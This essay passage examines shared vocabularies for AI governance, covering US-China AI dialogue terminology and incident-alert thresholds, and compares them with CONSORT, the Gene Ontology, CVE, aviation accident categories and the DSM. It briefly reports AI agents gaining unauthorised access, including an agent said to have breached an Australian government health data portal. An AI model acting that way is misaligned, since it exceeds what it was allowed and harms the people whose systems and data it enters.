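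Brookings reports that the dialogue led participants on both sides to agree that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, that people should oversee them, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi also publicly agreed on human control over nuclear use. The dialogue may have helped lead to that statement, but officials on both sides had their own reasons to make it.

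The glossary can't have caused the experts' agreement, because they agreed before they published any definitions. They apparently learned each other's meanings well enough by talking, and then decided that other people would need the definitions in writing. This is close to Galison's account of a contact language that grows out of joint work. So officials who weren't part of those conversations may get less from the glossary than its writers did, just as overhearers in the tangram experiments understood less than the people talking.

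The evidence for all this comes from the organisers, who naturally think their dialogue was worthwhile. Researchers could run a simple test by describing ten weapons to American and Chinese officers, giving only half of the officers the glossaries, and asking each officer which weapons the other side would call autonomous. If the glossaries work, the officers who have them should predict this more accurately.

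### The nuclear powers' glossary

The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) wrote common definitions of nuclear terms. Their working group, led by China, published a glossary of 227 terms in 2015. Rivals rarely agree on so much wording about their most dangerous weapons, and the glossary took several years to produce.

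Critics noted that the five had agreed mostly on technical terms and done little to settle the language of nuclear doctrine, where their policies differ most. The EU–US experts later similarly put off terms without fixed definitions. The American AI glossary can include more contentious definitions because it doesn't need Chinese experts to accept them. For example, it defines "strategic stability" as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use force against the other first.

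The nuclear glossary probably made meetings and translation easier, but it hasn't visibly restrained anyone. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 260 warheads in 2015 and about 600 by 2025. When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met for the first time as a group in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China presumably built more warheads because it wanted a larger arsenal, not because it misunderstood the terms. The theory of the prisoner's dilemma predicts this, since each side has an incentive to arm even when both understand each other.

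This does not make the glossary a failure, since common terms can help negotiators write a treaty once their governments want one. But it is a reason not to expect an AI glossary to make governments want a treaty.

### One dialogue with two names

The American and Chinese governments have started official talks on AI, after an earlier attempt under Biden, when they met in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed on a new official dialogue at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led its first session in the United States that September. According to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent told CNBC that he hoped the two sides would agree on the main risks, including runaway agents and attacks by groups outside government control.

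Within days, the two governments were using different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". A day later, China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The two passages are otherwise almost identical.

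The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but did not confirm that Xi shared the preference, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later, the ministry's spokesman still referred to a dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

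This is harmless for holding a meeting, since each delegation can use its own name for the dialogue, which becomes a boundary object of the kind Star and Griesemer described. Problems would arise if officials later defined "super intelligence" more narrowly than "artificial intelligence". The American text would then commit the two sides to alerts only about very capable systems, while the Chinese text would commit them to alerts about any AI system.

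American readers already face this ambiguity. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains that "SI" is commonly known as AI, but also quotes a member of Congress who wants to ban "artificial superintelligence". A reader who took the first definition literally would think she wanted to ban AI.

"Incident" is likely to cause more practical difficulty, because officials will have to decide when to send an alert. Neither the passages announcing the channel nor the Brookings glossary defines the term. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. The Hugging Face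 breach would require an alert under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

Triolo also pointed out that neither government can share information about an incident it hasn't heard about. Both would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. American state laws require some of this reporting, but the Hugging Face test suggests that a company might reasonably conclude that California's law didn't require a report.

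A government would also have reasons to stay quiet about a failure at one of its leading laboratories. Farrell and Rabin's analysis suggests that a detailed severity scale would therefore help little without independent checks. A single threshold based on something the other country can observe would be more credible. Unauthorised access to a foreign computer is a fairly good candidate, since the computer's owner may detect the intrusion and ask why no alert came. VOA mentions a similar case between friendlier governments, in which Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

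In a speech on 10 November about the aims of the next round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

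Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that when asked what "minimum" meant, he answered that they "didn't get into the definition". The next day he promised "joint guardrails", again without details. In the meantime he had told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed strong regulation of the technology. Until the two governments say what they mean by a guardrail, it will be hard for them to build one or even to disagree about one.

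Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account, quotes Xi's broader wish for AI always to remain "under human control". Involvement is a weaker requirement than control, since an officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds is involved in the decision but has hardly any control over it.

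Participants in the unofficial dialogue have already done some of the work of writing this down. In the American glossary, meaningful human control requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and weapons and training that allow effective control. The officer in the two-second example would fail to meet at least the first requirement. Official negotiators could start by comparing that entry with its closest Chinese equivalent and identifying which practices both would rule out.

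They may already have had a chance to do so. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gave 27 November as the date of the next session, but public accounts don't yet confirm that it took place.

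## Measured results in other fields: medicine, biology, computer security and aviation

Most AI vocabularies are too new for anyone to know what they have changed. Doctors, biologists, security engineers and accident investigators have used some shared vocabularies for about 25 years or longer, and researchers have measured the results of a few.

### A checklist for clinical trials

A good clinical trial assigns patients to treatments at random and hides the next assignment from whoever is enrolling them, a precaution called allocation concealment. If a doctor knew that the next patient would get a placebo, she might hold back someone who looked very ill, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Published reports often left these details out, so readers couldn't tell whether this might have happened.

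In 1996 a group of trialists, statisticians and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist and flow diagram for reporting trials. Journals introduced it mainly through their instructions to authors. *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* reports that more than 600 journals have endorsed it.

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a systematic review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. In the evaluations that compared journals endorsing CONSORT with other journals, the endorsing journals' reports were more complete on 25 of 27 measures. Five of the differences were statistically significant, including the one for an overall score. The table lists the other four, and the two measures on which endorsing journals did no better.

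| What the report described adequately | Endorsing journals relative to others | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 | 1.25–2.61 |
| Choice of sample size | 1.61 | 1.13–2.29 |
| Method of randomising | 1.59 | 1.38–1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01–1.14 |
| Treatments | 1.00 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56–1.62 |

If 30 of every 100 reports in other journals described concealment adequately, a ratio of 1.81 implies that about 54 of every 100 did in endorsing journals. The gains were largest for technical details that authors might not have thought to mention, whereas they presumably described the treatments anyway.

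None of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, and journals with careful editors may have been more likely to endorse it. But "endorsement" could mean only recommending CONSORT to authors, and the reviewers couldn't find out whether editors checked that authors followed it. Strict enforcement might therefore have a larger effect than they measured. Three of the five reviewers lead the CONSORT group and a fourth works for it, though they are frank about the weaknesses of the evidence.

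CONSORT changes how people report trials, but not necessarily how they run them. An author can satisfy the item on allocation concealment by admitting that there wasn't any. That still helps other researchers, who can give the trial less weight when they combine it with others. Requiring such details also makes CONSORT harder to satisfy with an empty "yes" than the NeurIPS question about following a code of ethics. But many authors still leave out required details. *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which introduces the latest version, calls the completeness of trial reports inadequate.

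### A vocabulary for genes

Biologists can describe the same gene function in many ways, which makes it hard for software to search their papers or combine their databases. The Gene Ontology gives each function, process and location in the cell a term, a definition and a number. "Cell adhesion", for example, is GO:0007155. Curators read papers, attach terms to gene products, and record the paper and kind of evidence behind each choice.

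*An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA* (Camon, Barrell and colleagues, 2005) reported the first study of whether curators agree on terms. Three curators each gave a colleague ten papers they had already annotated, and the colleague chose terms without seeing the originals. The colleague chose the same term 39% of the time, a broader or narrower version of it 19% of the time, and a term from a different branch of the ontology 43% of the time.

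With some 18,000 terms to choose from, two people would almost never match by chance, so these figures are better than they look. The three curators then reviewed all the terms together and judged 94% of the choices correct. They also found that a curator working alone identified 72% of the terms a paper could support. Most mismatches therefore arose because one curator had left out a correct term that another had chosen. The test was small, and the curators were judging their own work, but it shows why the level of agreement needed depends on the purpose. Someone can fill a gap in a gene database later, but if two regulators each overlooked a quarter of AI incidents, their yearly totals would be wrong, and they might not notice.

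The biologists who maintain the Gene Ontology use more than definitions to keep curators consistent. *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation* cites a study that found no link between a curator's education or experience and how much their choices varied. The ontology's maintainers respond with continuing training and discussion. *Gene Ontology annotations* also describes quality-control reports, meetings and regular conference calls, and *The Gene Ontology's Reference Genome Project* describes periodic checks in which several groups compare their work on the same genes.

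This effort has made new kinds of analysis possible. Suppose a laboratory finds 200 genes that are unusually active in a tumour, and 20 of them carry the term "DNA repair". If only 2% of all human genes carry that term, the laboratory would expect about four by chance, so the tumour probably involves DNA repair in some way. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the ontology as the standard tool for this kind of analysis. The analysis wouldn't work if every laboratory had its own name for DNA repair.

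Researchers can also combine results across species. Direct experimental evidence covers 68% of human protein-coding genes. Curators raised coverage to 82% by adding inferences from experiments on related genes in other organisms.

The vocabulary needs constant work. Over three years the maintainers added 768 terms and removed 4,173, leaving 39,906. Removing one set of terms, about proteins that bind to the packaging of DNA, meant reviewing more than 2,000 annotations by hand. *Automatic consistency assurance for literature-based gene ontology annotation* (Chen, Geard and colleagues, 2021) describes manual checking as infeasible as the literature grows, and proposes text-mining software to find inconsistencies. Language models may help too, but Aleksander and colleagues report a trial in which a model wrote plausible definitions with subtle errors that only the more expert curators noticed.

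### Numbers for software flaws

In the 1990s, each company that sold security scanners had its own names for software flaws. ISS, one of these companies, listed a flaw in the web program phf as "http-cgi-phf", while CERT, an emergency response centre, covered the same flaw in advisory CA-96.06. A customer with two scanners couldn't easily tell whether two warnings referred to the same flaw.

In 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that gives each publicly known security flaw a number. The phf flaw, for example, became CVE-1999-0067. The number doesn't indicate how dangerous a flaw is or who was at fault, so a software company and its critics can both use it.

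CVE is clearly widely used. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that people find tens of thousands of flaws a year, which eventually get CVE numbers, and that security staff around the world rely on the system. It is much harder to establish whether CVE has reduced break-ins, because attackers can also read the list.

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE would expire on the 16th. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the funding hours before it expired, according to eSecurity Planet's *Funding Crisis Averted* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* puts the agreement at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months, to March 2026.

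CVE, which a whole industry used, had come within hours of losing its funding. A security company benefits from CVE whether or not it pays, so each company has a reason to let others pay. The existing numbers would have survived a shutdown, but companies might have started naming new flaws themselves, which is the problem CVE was meant to solve. Some members of CVE's board had suggested moving it to an independent foundation, and Hackread's *CVE Program Stays Online as CISA Backs Temporary MITRE Extension* reports that the security company Qualys promised support. A foundation would make CVE less dependent on one government but would still need funding.

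### Categories for aircraft accidents

Accident investigators' problem is closer to that of the AI incident databases, because they have to sort events as well as number them. *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)* explains that in 1999 aviation organisations had no standard way to describe safety events, and existing taxonomies often had no categories for the hazards of new technology. The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, set up a joint team that year to write common categories.

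The CAST/ICAO team created categories of aviation accident so that people could analyse accident data in support of safety work, according to its *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017). One category is "controlled flight into terrain", in which the crew fly a working aircraft into the ground without realising it. Another is "loss of control". The wreckage might look much the same in both cases, but a terrain alarm could prevent the first kind of accident, and better training in recovering from a stall could prevent the second.

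ICAO has a standing group that reviews how countries classify reportable accidents involving aeroplanes over 5,700 kg. Its members come from about 17 countries and from manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus. This central review probably does more to keep classifications consistent than further refining the definitions would. AI incident databases have editors, but no comparable group reviews classifications across several databases.

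The common categories haven't replaced all the others. ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* describes the Australian investigator's own scheme, which is structured similarly to ICAO's. The agency believes that keeping the scheme simple greatly improves the quality of its data, and adds a category only for events that are frequent or important. In the Asia-Pacific region, ICAO officials mapped the categories of an existing airspace-monitoring programme onto the common ones to study the risk of mid-air collisions. This crosswalk has a definite use, which some of those published by AI companies and regulators lack.

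It's hard to say how much safer the categories have made flying, because airlines also got better alarms, engines and training over the same years. Some of those improvements may have come from studying pooled accident data.

### Psychiatric diagnoses

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* calls the ultimate authority for diagnosis, treatment and insurance coverage of mental illness. The third edition, in 1980, introduced explicit criteria for each disorder so that two clinicians would be more likely to give the same patient the same diagnosis.

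*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports how well clinicians at 11 academic centres agreed on diagnoses when using the fifth edition. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Of the 23 diagnoses with reasonably precise results, five had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.60 or higher, nine had one between 0.40 and 0.59, and nine had a lower one.

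Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had a kappa of 0.67. Major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, had a kappa of 0.28, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose a disorder in 30 of the same 100 patients. If they chose at random, about nine patients would get the diagnosis from both. At a kappa of 0.28, about 15 would, and at 0.67, about 23.

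The criteria for major depression hadn't changed since the previous edition, so new wording can't explain the low score. Regier and colleagues suggest that the score was low because the patients who meet the criteria vary so much and many also have other disorders. Two clinicians who hear the same things from a patient might agree on PTSD but disagree on depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, because one diagnoses all four and the other decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms.

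Whether these results are acceptable depends on which kappa values count as good. Regier and colleagues label a kappa of 0.40 "good". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, objected to lowering the standard and cited a study of children's skin lesions whose researchers called 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". Hasin, Auriacombe and colleagues note that alcohol use disorder scored 0.40 in the new trials, whereas earlier studies of alcohol dependence had found 0.66 to 0.82. Some of that drop may be because the new trials were a harder test. They took ordinary patients with all their other conditions, while the trials for the previous edition had used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, who often rated the same videotaped interview.

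A more serious objection is that clinicians could agree perfectly and still be using the wrong categories. Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, raised this objection just before the DSM's fifth edition appeared, in *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), a post republished on The Health Care Blog. He called the manual "at best, a dictionary". He thought it had gotten clinicians to use terms in the same way, but that its diagnoses were only a consensus about which symptoms go together. He compared this to classifying heart disease by the type of chest pain. He said his institute, a major funder of research, would move away from the DSM's categories.

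The manual stayed in use. That same month, *DSM-5 and RDoC*, a joint statement by Insel and Lieberman, the president-elect of the psychiatric association, presented better diagnostics as a goal for future research while patients and doctors used the best tools they had. Insurers have to keep paying claims while scientists look for better categories. But researchers had also recruited patients by DSM diagnosis for decades. If a diagnosis mixes several illnesses, a drug that works for one of them may appear to do little. A common vocabulary helped these researchers compare their results, but it may also have led them to make the same mistake.

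### Do the successes have anything in common?

Narrow scope looks like an advantage, but clear boundaries seem to matter more than small categories. CVE only assigns numbers to security flaws, CONSORT only covers how to report a trial, and the Gene Ontology is huge but each of its terms is narrow. Some of the DSM's broader diagnoses also did well. Autism spectrum disorder, which merged several earlier diagnoses, scored 0.69 for reliability, while a proposed category for mixed anxiety and depression scored about zero because clinicians couldn't reliably separate it from similar diagnoses. A narrow list also won't give people a reason to cooperate, as the nuclear powers' glossary showed.

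Requiring people to use a vocabulary gets it adopted but doesn't ensure that they apply it consistently. American clinicians had a strong reason to use the DSM's terms because insurers relied on the manual, yet they still disagreed about diagnoses of depression. A requirement also makes bad categories harder to abandon, since a clinician who stopped using the DSM while others kept it would have trouble getting paid. The Gene Ontology and CVE, by contrast, spread largely because people found them useful. CONSORT might be the best candidate for a stronger requirement, because its items are specific enough for an editor to check.

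All of these vocabularies have had maintainers, and the CVE crisis shows what can happen when their funding is uncertain. But maintenance isn't enough by itself. Experts spent more than a decade preparing the DSM's fifth edition, and psychiatrists can still disagree about a diagnosis. The aviation reviewers and gene curators also had better evidence to work with. An investigator can check a classification against flight recorders, and a curator can check a term against an experiment. A psychiatrist mostly has the patient's account and behaviour, with no laboratory test to settle a disagreement with a colleague.

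Publishing numbered or dated versions lets people correct mistakes without making old records unreadable. Aleksander and colleagues tell researchers to cite the release of the Gene Ontology they used, because a later one could change their results. The DSM has also had numbered editions for decades, but its criteria for depression stayed the same, so a new edition doesn't guarantee that mistakes get fixed. Revision can also make evaluations harder to compare. Turner and colleagues had to separate evaluations of the 1996 and 2001 checklists for items that had changed too much between versions.

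### Where AI is different

The model behind a chatbot can change several times a year under the same product name, whereas a protein that curators described in 2005 still does the same thing today. An incident report that gives only the product name may therefore soon be impossible to interpret. The aviation team published revisions in 2013 and 2017, and the second included a note on exhausted batteries under the fuel category. A vocabulary for AI agents would need revising far more often than every four years, because AI systems develop new kinds of failure as they gain new abilities.

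Competing companies can share a vocabulary. Boeing and Airbus, for example, both take part in ICAO's reviews. But governments investigate air accidents independently and can examine the wreckage, whereas the developer usually holds the logs when an AI system fails. Security researchers can look for flaws in software they have bought, even if the seller objects, but they can't examine a model that a company is still testing internally. A shared category for deceptive behaviour would be of limited use if only the developer's employees could apply it.

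Disagreements about values are harder to resolve. Two curators who disagree about a protein can look for another experiment, but no experiment will settle whether political polarisation counts as a harm. AI is closer to psychiatry than to biology in this respect, and in both AI and psychiatry money depends on the labels. A diagnosis can determine whether an insurer pays for treatment, and the label "high-risk" can determine which legal duties a product's developer has. People with something to gain from a boundary will argue about where it lies, however well the definition is drafted.

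CVE is probably the easiest of the five to copy for AI incidents. The OECD and California could keep their different definitions of an incident and still attach the same number to the same event, which would let researchers see where the two sets of records overlap. The system would need continued funding and someone to decide what counts as one event, a question the Dutch childcare benefits scandal has already raised.
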